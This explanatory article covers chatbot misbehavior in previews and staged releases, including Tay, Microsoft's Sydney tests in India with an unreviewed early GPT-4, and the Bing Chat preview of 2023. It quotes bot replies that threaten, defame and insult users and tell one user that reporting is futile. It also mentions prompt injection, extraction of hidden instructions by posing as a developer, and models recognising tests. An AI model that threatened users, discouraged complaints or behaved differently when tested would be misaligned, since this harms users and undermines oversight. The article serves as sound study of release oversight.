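# Chatbot misbehavior in limited previews, public demos and staged beta releases

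## How chatbots reach outside users before launch

Companies that build chatbots usually give an unfinished version to people outside the company before a full launch. These users may be invited testers, people who joined a waiting list, or ordinary customers who are placed in a live experiment without having asked to take part.

During the February 2023 preview of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it angrily broke off chats when users questioned its answers, as TechRadar reported in *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. An engineer can log such an exchange as a test result, since previews are meant to find faults. The user, or an editor at a public database of AI failures, can call it an incident. The choice of label depends partly on facts that vary between trials: who was using the system, what the company had told them, where complaints went and who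 could switch the system off.

### The usual order of release

Chatbots commonly move from internal testing to selected outsiders, small live experiments, public demos, waitlisted previews and then general release. No standard sets this order, and companies skip stages or run two at once. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged AI systems along six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and found no body with the authority to decide what counts as a responsible release.

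*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) describes how Microsoft releases ordinary software to widening "rings" of users, starting with its own staff. The first ring, called dogfood, consists of the developers and some employees who have volunteered to try new features. It has from under a hundred to several hundred people and lasts up to a week. The next ring has hundreds or thousands of other employees. Users send comments to the product team while instruments record crashes and loading times. If one of those measures worsens by about 10 percent, the team should stop the rollout, and it can set the system to shut down automatically in extreme cases.

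Tests for crashes don't catch a chatbot that insults people, so its makers need other checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists automated test sets, then hands-on sessions in which the company's own experts talk to the model ("vibe checks"), then safety evaluations. OpenAI's most advanced models also go through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw harmful output from the system. Microsoft also red-teamed GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the Bing chatbot. That work began in late summer 2022 on a version without added safeguards, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023).

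Some red-teamers come from outside the developer. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened at Columbia, lists auditors and expert red-teamers among those who may get access before the general public. These trusted testers know the system is unfinished, because they were given access to look for faults, and they report to the developer. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also revoke their access. It cannot be sure who is using the model, though, because testers can share screens and passwords, as Solaiman pointed out.

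Small live experiments reach people who never volunteered. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a random sample of users and compares them with users who keep the old one. Microsoft's word for a live experiment of this kind is a flight. The method works without telling anyone, and users may not notice. Xia and colleagues cited a 2013 change to the font colors on Bing's results pages that almost nobody could see without both versions side by side. It brought in about $10 million a year. OpenAI runs its A/B tests after the safety checks and watches thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. The product team can end the experiment, but what it mostly sees is averages, and averages are blunt. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

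n = 16σ² / (μΔ)²

where μ is the average of the measure, σ its standard deviation and Δ the relative change the team wants to detect. Halving Δ quadruples n. A dogfood ring can therefore reliably show only changes of about 10 percent, while a test on millions of users can show half a percent or less. An insult to one user in ten thousand would barely move such a figure, and unless that user complained the team might never know.

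A public demo lets anyone try a model that the company wants to show or study but does not offer as a finished product. Microsoft put Tay, an early example, on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to study conversation, and promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Some users fed it racist and sexist phrases. Tay repeated some of these on request, but it also produced offensive replies of its own, including a denial of the Holocaust. Because the tweets were public, people could see these replies without anyone reporting them. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, called it a research project that went awry. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, lists Microsoft's apology, *Learning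 from Tay's introduction* (2016), under an incident.

In a waitlisted preview, people sign up and the company decides how fast to let them in. A "limited" preview can still be large. Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing as a limited preview "expanding to millions soon", and Fortune (2023) reported that more than a million people had tried it within two weeks. Microsoft's *Bing preview experience guide* (2023) warned users of unexpected or inaccurate results, asked them to use their judgment, and pointed them to feedback buttons and a flag icon for harmful replies. It also described the search engine as safe and suggested using it to plan a meal or write a wedding speech. Users were therefore both testers and customers. Microsoft kept control of the preview, requiring people to sign in and changing the system daily in response to what it learned.

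General release opens the product to everyone, often as a staged rollout to growing groups. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group, because the provider can then update or withdraw every copy of a hosted system with little disruption. Companies may tell users little at this stage. OpenAI admitted in May 2025 that it had not announced one ChatGPT update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A company can withdraw a model only if it keeps the model on its own machines. Solaiman recounted that Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it run) leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

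### Why real users see different behavior

A language model is a program that predicts words from the text it receives, so its behavior depends on that text. For each reply in Bing, Microsoft sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, standing instructions and the top web search results. Laboratory testers choose or imitate these inputs. After release, the company controls only the instructions, and the other inputs can weaken the effect of even good instructions.

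Users often ask chatbots for things their developers did not plan for. A week into the preview of its new Bing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that people were using the search tool for "social entertainment", which it had not fully envisioned. It added that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Microsoft was defending a decision it had already made, but its engineers had reached much the same view about ordinary software years earlier, when Xia and colleagues judged full laboratory testing extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

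The number of conversations also matters. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A test of one million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of catching it. A popular chatbot will have ten million conversations after release, so a user is likely to encounter the failure.

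Each reply in a chat becomes part of the text from which the model produces the next, so one odd reply can lead to more. Microsoft found that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or drift from the intended tone. It suspected that the model was losing track of which question it was answering, and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Such chats were unusual, and Microsoft later told preview users that about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But a test made up of short exchanges would not show how the model behaves in long ones.

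Live web results add text that neither the company nor the user wrote. Because these results change from day to day, a test that passed on Monday may draw on different pages on Tuesday. OpenAI ran into this difficulty when it tried to reproduce real use before release. Its imperfect imitation of the live environment, including web searches, was the largest source of error in its estimates.

Outside users can also provoke a chatbot into misbehaving. Red-teamers try to do the same, but they are few and work for a limited time. Tay was exposed to a crowd that shared tricks in public and could see at once which ones worked. Users can have a similar effect without malice, since a model that mirrors tone can answer an irritated message with an irritated reply.

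Newer models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, a problem Tay's makers did not face. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled almost all of the traditional test material as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real traffic. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, deletes the last reply and has the new model write it again. GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1 percent of these replays as tests, and forecasts of how often a fault would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the technique requires a stock of real conversations, and people may use a new kind of product in ways that no earlier conversations cover.

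### What the words mean

A test finding is a fault that a test reveals and the developer treats as information for its own use. Deployment means making a system available for real use, but laws and databases define it differently, so a preview may count as deployment under some definitions and not others.

The AI Incident Database has the most developed definitions of the remaining terms. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An AI issue is an alleged harm or near harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. The database's editors proposed this category in 2022 because reports that described a danger but no qualifying event were accumulating in their queue (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing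 AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*).

An event is a near harm only if the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system stopped it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not qualify. By the same reasoning, an insult that the chatbot's own filter blocks before anyone reads it would not normally be a near harm.

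Other organizations use different terms. In *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI hazard as a case where a system's development, use or malfunction could plausibly lead to an incident. Aviation, from which the AI field borrowed much of its thinking, reserves "accident" for serious cases. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out, which is an incident but becomes an accident if it burns someone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

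### What hangs on the label

Whether a chatbot's insult is labeled a test finding or an incident affects who hears about it. A test finding goes to the people building the product and can stop there. An incident report can go to an outside body with some oversight of the product. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists what such a body might do with the report, from spotting new risks to helping insurers price them.

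The public may never get a record of a chatbot's failures. Real conversations are private, so the best evidence about a model's behavior often stays with the company that built it, as OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026. Outsiders depend heavily on what users and journalists choose to publish. In 2022, according to McGregor and colleagues, most reports in the AI Incident Database came from the popular press, which favors failures that make a good story. The database's founders wanted to follow the better example of commercial aviation, which keeps a shared archive of its failures. According to the database, this practice is partly responsible for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

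A legal duty to report may also depend on the classification. McGregor and colleagues noted that operators in American aviation must always report accidents, but need not report lesser incidents unless an authority demands it. They expected AI law to develop a similar split, and argued that a lower tier would encourage companies to disclose first and settle the category later, particularly if disclosure spared them a penalty. Companies have begun to write such duties into their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers incident response and addresses legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI uses investigations of "serious incidents" and "critical safety incidents" in its risk assessments, though an insult from a chatbot in a preview would ordinarily be far too minor to count as either.

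The launch date may also depend on how a fault is labeled, because a finding can delay a product only if the company has decided that faults of that type justify a delay. Until 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to block releases. In May 2025 it committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test results looked good. Once outsiders have the system, the company can still postpone a wider release, but to protect people already using the chatbot it has to patch it, restrict it or take it down, as Microsoft did with Tay.

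## Microsoft's Sydney tests in India, 2020 to 2022

Microsoft began testing a chatbot named Sydney on Bing users in India in late 2020, more than two years before it announced the new Bing. In November 2022, a user there complained on the company's support forum that the bot had turned abusive and claimed that nobody would listen to a report about it. Few people outside the forum paid attention until February 2023, when the new Bing began to insult users elsewhere. In June 2024, Microsoft admitted that some of the test results had come from an early version of GPT-4, which the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed in advance.

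### Trials on earlier models

Microsoft put its first simple chatbots into Bing in 2017. Warren reported in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* (2023) that they relied on machine reading comprehension, which finds answers in a given text and was less powerful than OpenAI's GPT models. Some of them served individual websites. By 2021 Microsoft had moved toward a single bot for general questions, codenamed Sydney. Caitlin Roulston, the company's director of communications, told Warren's outlet, The Verge, that testing had begun in India in late 2020 on "earlier models". Mikhail Parakhin, an executive in charge of Bing, later tweeted that the first version ran on Turing-Megatron, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, and that the team had then gradually changed it.

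The tests spread to a few countries during 2021. Some users in India and China found the bot in the first half of that year, and by late 2021 others had noticed that it called itself Sydney. Microsoft mentioned only India in its statements to the press, but there is also good evidence for Indonesia. When someone on Twitter asked Parakhin which markets had had Sydney, he answered that it was mostly India and Indonesia. He gave no dates or user numbers for either country.

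In 2021, Bing displayed the notice "This is an experimental AI-powered Chat on Bing.com" before the bot's first reply. The notice indicated that the product was unfinished, but not which model people were talking to or where they could complain. Warren found it in the 2021 interface, and it is unclear whether Microsoft still displayed it in November 2022. Sydney simply answered some of the people who used Bing, which made them more like subjects of a live experiment than members of a waitlisted preview.

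In the summer of 2022 OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's head of search and AI, called it "game-changing", and the company combined it with Bing's search results in a system named Prometheus, the basis of the new Bing. Sources familiar with the early work told Warren that Sydney had far less personality until late 2022. If so, users in India may have used a noticeably different bot, still named Sydney, toward the end of the tests.

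### The complaint of November 23, 2022

A week before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta started a thread on Microsoft's support forum to complain about "Sidney". The programmer Simon Willison later linked to the thread in a blog post that reused its title, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023).

The trouble started with a comparison. Sydney "became rude", Gupta wrote, after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* (2023) gives a slightly sharper version, in which Gupta had told the bot that Sophia's AI was better. (The spelling of the name varies.)

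Gupta then asked to discuss this misbehavior with the bot's creator. Sydney called the attempt futile and Gupta "desperate or delusional". It claimed its creator was away on a secret mission to expose Sophia and save the world, and that Sophia was "a human enemy". It also asked to end the conversation.

Gupta stayed and threatened to report Sydney. According to the transcript in Mollman's Fortune article *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023), Sydney answered that Gupta could not report it to anyone, that nobody would believe or help, and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, Sydney called that futile too and said Gupta was "either delusional or paranoid". In another reply, Sydney wrote that it did not want feedback and would not learn from it because it was "perfect and superior".

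Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* (2023) pointed out that Gupta contributed to the escalation, growing more aggressive as the chat went on, swearing at the bot and threatening to expose it. Parakhin later described a failure that fits this pattern. He said that if a user writes rude or strange messages for several turns, the model can lose track of who said what and start predicting the user's next message instead of answering. An angry user would then get angry replies. But Parakhin was talking about the February 2023 preview, and his explanation fits the later insults better than the first ones, which by Gupta's account followed only an unflattering comparison.

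Few readers would believe the story about the secret mission. The claims about reporting were more troublesome because a user who believed that complaints reached no one might well not send any, and a test with outside users depends on their complaints. Sydney's remark about feedback was roughly right about its own program, since a language model of this kind does not retrain itself in the middle of a chat. But it was wrong about the product, which Microsoft was changing on the basis of such tests.

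Another user in the thread wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely", according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023). *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* (Al-Sibai, 2023) describes a December 5 post in which a user argued with Sydney about who ran Twitter. Elon Musk had bought the company in October, but the bot insisted that Parag Agrawal was still its chief executive and accused the user of spreading disinformation. Sydney attacked this user for correcting a factual mistake unrelated to Sophia or the bot's creator, so its hostility was not limited to Gupta's conversation.

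### Is the transcript genuine?

Fortune could not confirm that Sydney wrote the replies Gupta posted, and Al-Sibai could not verify the transcripts in the thread either. When Mollman asked Microsoft about the exchange, the company did not comment. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, first thought the thread was a hoax but later decided it wasn't.

The best evidence that the thread is genuine is its date. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses months ago* (2023) found from the thread's history that nobody had edited the original question or the replies since posting them. Its reporter also recognized the sentence patterns and smiling emoji of the February 2023 bot. A forger in November 2022 would have had to predict, more than two months ahead, a style that hardly anyone had seen. Some people already knew the name Sydney, but knowing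 the name would not have been enough to imitate the style.

The thread is weaker evidence about the whole conversation. Gupta chose what to paste and could have left out or altered messages. The press knew so little about Gupta that Mollman wrote "he" and Matsakis wrote "she". A user certainly complained of abuse on November 23, 2022, and Sydney very probably produced replies much like those in the post. If the complete exchange still exists, with the instructions and any search results the model received, it would be in Microsoft's records.

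### What Microsoft told the press in February 2023

On February 19, 2023, twelve days after the launch of the new Bing, Parakhin tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the mapping firm Nomic, posted a link on Mastodon to Gupta's thread. He wrote that Microsoft seemed to have tried the bot in India and Indonesia before the United States, with some of the same problems. Marcus wrote about the thread in his newsletter on February 21. Matsakis reported that Parakhin later acknowledged his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

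Microsoft's spokespeople gave slightly different accounts of the tests. They told Digital Trends and Al-Sibai that testing had begun "more than a year ago", without naming a country. They told The Verge and Matsakis that it had begun in India in late 2020. In both versions, they said insights from the tests had helped the company build the new preview, but they gave no examples. Matsakis objected that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the India tests or what it might have learned from them, and called such information the bare minimum for a company that lists transparency among its principles.

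The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023) came closest to linking the complaints to the company's engineering. It reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its Bing models to fix aggressive replies of the kind users had posted since November, and that some of the complaints concerned an older model. If that is accurate, somebody at Microsoft was working on hostile replies well before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's "zero". The report and his statement could both be true if the engineers who saw the problem were not the people who briefed him.

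Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, defended the preview by telling a New York Times columnist that such behavior "would be impossible to discover in the lab". But the India tests had already put the bot in front of real users, who found the behavior and described it on Microsoft's own website. Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had been either ignorant of its chatbot's behavior or negligent in releasing it. A milder possibility is that employees saw the complaints and assumed that a newer model would not have the same fault. Matsakis was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but not for forgetting after Tay that users can provoke chatbots into abuse.

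### The Deployment Safety Board

The question of who had approved the tests arose only in 2024. It concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint review body of Microsoft and OpenAI that few people outside the two companies knew about. *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* (Microsoft, 2023), a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit, describes the board. The companies had set up its processes in 2021, before any law required such a body. They agreed on capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs a review before its first release or its use in a product.

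For each review, staff prepared documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board also examined what the model could do. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product. According to the paper, several models had gone through the joint process, including GPT-4. GPT-4's later release did go through it, but the paper did not mention the India flight.

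### Kokotajlo's account and Microsoft's reversal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until he resigned in April 2024. That June, he helped organize an open letter calling for more transparency and better whistleblower protection at AI companies, and he described the India tests to Kevin Roose of The New York Times as an example of safety rules that rarely slowed anything down. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

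Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said that the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The NZ Herald published the original version of the article, with only the denial.

Microsoft reversed itself later in 2024, after publication. Shaw said that more research had turned up "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version of the model" that eventually became GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

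Roose wrote that Microsoft had confirmed Kokotajlo's allegations. The company clearly confirmed only that it had used the early GPT-4 and that there had been no prior review. Those admissions are strong evidence because they went against its own interest. Shaw's second statement, as Roose reported it, did not cover how the board found out or what it did next. Those points rest on Kokotajlo's account, and he seems to have known at least part of the story secondhand.

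Microsoft could have argued that a small live experiment was not a release and needed no review, but by Roose's account Shaw did not, and the board later approved the tests. Both companies therefore seem to have considered the flight within the board's remit. Shaw's mention in early 2023 of a "predecessor" to the board doesn't fit with Microsoft's own paper, which dates the joint board's processes to 2021. The body may have changed its name or form in between, and its written thresholds may have been looser in 2022 than a year later.

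When Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, first answered this serious allegation in a major newspaper, about a year and a half after the tests, he did not know which company's model users in India had been talking to. He may have asked the wrong people, or the records may have been hard to find. Either way, Microsoft's other early statements about the tests, including those from February 2023, deserve some caution.

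### OpenAI's directors and the 2026 trial

OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the DSB, controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. One independent director learned of the unapproved test in India from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended, according to Windows Central's summary of a March 2025 book excerpt by Keach Hagey, a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) called the test the first use of GPT-4 outside OpenAI's controlled environment and listed it among the breaches that hardened the independent directors against Altman. The board removed him in November 2023, but he returned within days.

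The India test was one of several grievances. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later found it had approved only one. That episode concerned other features, so it is not evidence about the India test.

Some retellings seem to go further than Hagey's reporting supports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #12* (2025) that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the India test. The other summaries of Hagey support only the narrower claim that Altman did not tell the directors about it. It is not publicly known whether he knew about the test before it started.

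The tests came up again in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial. Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, argued that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. His lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she pointed to Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she thought it important "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people could rely on the company to follow its own procedures.

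Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI firm. Her testimony added little to the facts about India, since Microsoft had admitted the central ones two years earlier, but it gave a reason to care about a test whose known harm was a few insults. She assessed the risk after years of experience with GPT-4, but in 2022 the model was new, and part of the board's job was to find out what it could do. If a company skips the review whenever it expects a model to be harmless, it is relying on the guess that the review is meant to check.

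The jury also heard from Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman. Business Today, summarizing Hagey, named her among the directors who discovered that Altman had misrepresented safety approvals. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that all three witnesses on the day Campbell testified, including a former director, suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

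Another witness, OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, described a second attempt to avoid the safety board. She testified that Altman had once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Hagey describes a matching episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. The episode has no direct bearing on Microsoft's test in India, but it supports Campbell's concern about precedent because, on Murati's evidence, the review process had come under pressure more than once.

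### Which model insulted Gupta?

Microsoft has confirmed that an early GPT-4 was in a small flight in India in 2022, and Gupta complained from India in November 2022. Nobody has shown that the unreviewed GPT-4 wrote the replies in Gupta's thread. When Microsoft admitted to the flight, it did not give dates or mention the complaint.

The timing and the style of the replies suggest that Sydney was running on GPT-4. OpenAI had shared its new model in summer 2022, and Warren's sources said Sydney's personality changed late that year. The replies closely resemble those of the February 2023 bot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Kokotajlo also linked the unapproved test to reports of strange behavior toward users.

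On the other side is the size of the flight. If the new model handled a share *f* of Sydney's conversations, and was *r* times as likely as the older model to produce an exchange like Gupta's, then the odds that the new model was responsible are

f × r / (1 − f)

to one. Neither number is public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the flight covered 2 percent of conversations. The new model would then have to be about 49 times as prone to such outbursts before it became the likelier source. That isn't absurd. Parakhin knew of no complaints of this kind from a year of testing, and then several turned up within months of the new model's arrival. But he had missed the forum thread, so he may have missed older complaints too.

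Microsoft called Sydney an "older model," but that description also fits an early GPT-4, which was older than the version in the February 2023 preview. The company's first denial that it had used OpenAI's models in India was wrong. Shaw's phrase "mixed in results" may mean that one conversation could contain replies from two models. The GPT-4 flight is a plausible source, perhaps the more likely one, but only Microsoft's logs could confirm it.

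### Did the complaint reach anyone who could act?

The only Microsoft employee known to have answered on the forum was a customer service representative. She did not understand the post and asked whether it was "regarding a Bing issue", Matsakis reported. Her confusion is understandable, since Sydney was a codename for an unannounced feature and Gupta's post contained long passages about a secret mission and a robot called Sophia. In *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023), Willison guessed that the post was so strange that support staff never passed it on, so nobody on the relevant teams saw the thread. Parakhin's surprise in February fits this guess.

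His tweets also suggest why the team had no other way of noticing. He wrote that it had concentrated on accuracy, security and the usual questions of responsible AI, and that most people sent the bot only one to three messages. Long quarrels were therefore rare, and a team that mostly watched typical use would have had trouble seeing them. The forum could have made up for that if someone there had known what Sydney was and whom to tell.

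Kokotajlo's account suggests otherwise. If the safety board learned of the test from reports of strange behavior before Microsoft expanded it, then people with the authority to object had some warning before the February launch. Those reports may or may not have included Gupta's. No public document shows whether the forum thread reached the Bing team or the board. The forum had gone offline by July 2025, when Willison updated his post with a link to an archived copy.

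## Bing Chat's limited preview, February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing to outsiders on February 7, 2023, eleven weeks after Deepa Gupta's complaint from India. Over the next ten days, preview users published conversations in which the chatbot insulted a reporter, threatened a student and a professor, and told a married columnist that it loved him. Microsoft blamed long chats and capped them at five turns, each a question and its answer, but raised the cap to 30 by June. Some hostile replies came early in a chat, so length cannot have been the only cause.

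### Who got in and what they were told

Anyone could try sample queries on Bing's home page, but the chat required a Microsoft account and a place on a waitlist. People could move up the waitlist by making Bing their default search engine and installing its app, according to Reuters' *How to get Microsoft's new AI-enhanced Bing* (2023). Although this was a good way to win customers, it was an odd way to choose testers, because neither step had anything to do with skill at finding faults.

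More than a million people joined the waitlist in 48 hours, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft gets over 1 million sign-ups for AI-powered Bing preview* (2023) reported. On February 15 Microsoft described its testers as "a select set of people in over 169 countries".

In its launch announcement, Microsoft said it needed real-world feedback to improve its models. It was already promising to admit millions of people, so it had planned to expand the test before it knew the results.

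Microsoft's guide for preview users warned of inaccurate or offensive results, but it did not warn that the bot might become hostile to the user or that long chats were riskier than short ones. It advised people to ask questions "as if you were talking to a person". Chats had no length limit at launch. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, later told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long conversations that became personal (GBH, *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things*, 2023).

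### A quarrel about the year

On February 12, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where the new *Avatar* sequel was showing. The bot answered that the film was not out yet and would be released on December 16, 2022. Asked for the current date, it correctly gave February 12, 2023. When the user pointed out the contradiction, it insisted that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and later called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". It then threatened to end the conversation unless the user apologized, changed the subject or came back with "a better attitude". A button under the message let the user admit to being wrong and apologize.

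In *Bing*, Willison (2023) thought the exchange looked like a prank but was fairly sure it was real, because it resembled other reports and the user's Reddit history seemed genuine. He also reprinted a leaked copy of the bot's hidden instructions, which gave the model's knowledge cutoff as some point in 2021. If that is right, a film due in late 2022 would still have been upcoming in all of the model's training data. After the bot gave the wrong answer, its later replies may simply have continued the argument.

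Another Reddit user, yaosio, asked whether the bot remembered their previous session. It claimed that it did, displayed an empty box, and then wrote that it felt sad and scared. When yaosio explained that its designers had built it to forget, it asked a string of questions, including "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" Willison attributed the exchange to a language model that had absorbed too much science fiction, not to an existential crisis. Yaosio had asked about the bot's feelings, but said the conversation had turned gloomy by accident.

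### Reporters and their articles

Bing Chat was harsher with people who brought up its bad press. Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, asked it about its past mistakes. It denied them, complained about earlier news coverage and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he pressed it to explain itself, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, mocked his height, face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. O'Brien noted in *Is Bing too belligerent?* that the defensive replies began after only a handful of questions.

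Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told O'Brien that Microsoft was "disingenuous" to treat such failures as a matter of tone, since the bot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. The murder claim supports his criticism, because it would have been just as false and damaging to O'Brien in a friendly voice.

On February 13, a Reddit user called mirobin described confronting Bing Chat by asking it to read an Ars Technica article about Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who had extracted the bot's hidden instructions. Liu had used prompt injection, which means typing text that gets a model to ignore its designers' instructions. The bot became hostile and ended the chat. Ars Technica then asked two other people with access to run similar prompts. Edwards (2023) reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* that the bot's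 wording varied but it kept rejecting the article, calling it a hoax and accusing Liu of faking his screenshots. Microsoft had already confirmed to The Verge that Liu's method worked.

The Ars Technica case is better evidence than a single screenshot because several people got the same reaction. It also shows that the bot reacted this way with little provocation. Mirobin wanted an argument, but asking a search engine to read a news article and then disagreeing with its summary is normal.

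### Threats to von Hagen and Lazar

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, obtained Bing Chat's hidden instructions by posing as an OpenAI developer and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked the bot what it knew and honestly thought about him. It listed personal details available online and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", as TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reported. In a version Willison reprinted, the bot first searched the web for von Hagen's name and for "Bing Chat". It then wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first, and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again.

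The remark about the rules sounds less spontaneous in context, because von Hagen had asked the bot whether protecting the rules or not harming him was more important, and it picked one of the two. However, the bot added the threat to report him on its own.

Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the bot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", added that it could expose and ruin him, and then deleted its messages. Lazar wrote in the tweet, which My Modern Met reproduced, that the bot had threatened to kill him "for exposing its plans" to the columnist Kevin Roose. This suggests he had mentioned Roose's conversation to the bot, though it doesn't show how hard he pushed. The AI Incident Database files TIME's article on these threats under incident 503.

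The bot could not carry out its threats, since it could only search the web and write in a chat window. Von Hagen told TIME that for this reason he did not feel at risk, though he was worried about more capable systems.

O'Brien also saw the bot erase a toxic answer within seconds and change the subject to the full name of the cereal mascot Cap'n Crunch. Microsoft has described filters that check the bot's output and can withhold a reply or steer the user to another topic. The most likely explanation for the deletions is that the bot displayed its words as it produced them, and the filter flagged the text as harmful only after the user could read it.

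### Two hours with Kevin Roose

In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), published on February 16, the New York Times columnist Roose recalled that only a week earlier he had named Bing his favorite search engine, ahead of Google. He then talked to the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it was in love with him and insisted that he did not love his spouse. When Roose answered that he and his spouse had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, the chatbot called it "a boring Valentine's Day dinner", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023).

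Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. According to GBH, the bot gave him a detailed list of things to consider, then went back to saying it wanted to love him and be loved by him. Roose said he could not sleep that night.

Roose admitted that he had pushed the bot "out of its comfort zone" in a way most users would not, according to *I want to destroy whatever I want*. His conversation is therefore weak evidence about ordinary searches, but better evidence about what could happen if a lonely or distressed person talked to the bot all evening. Microsoft had invited many people without knowing which of them might do that.

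### Microsoft's explanation

On February 15, Microsoft attributed the chatbot's misbehavior to chats of 15 or more questions and the model's tendency to mirror its users' tone. It called this "a non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting" and said most users would not run into it.

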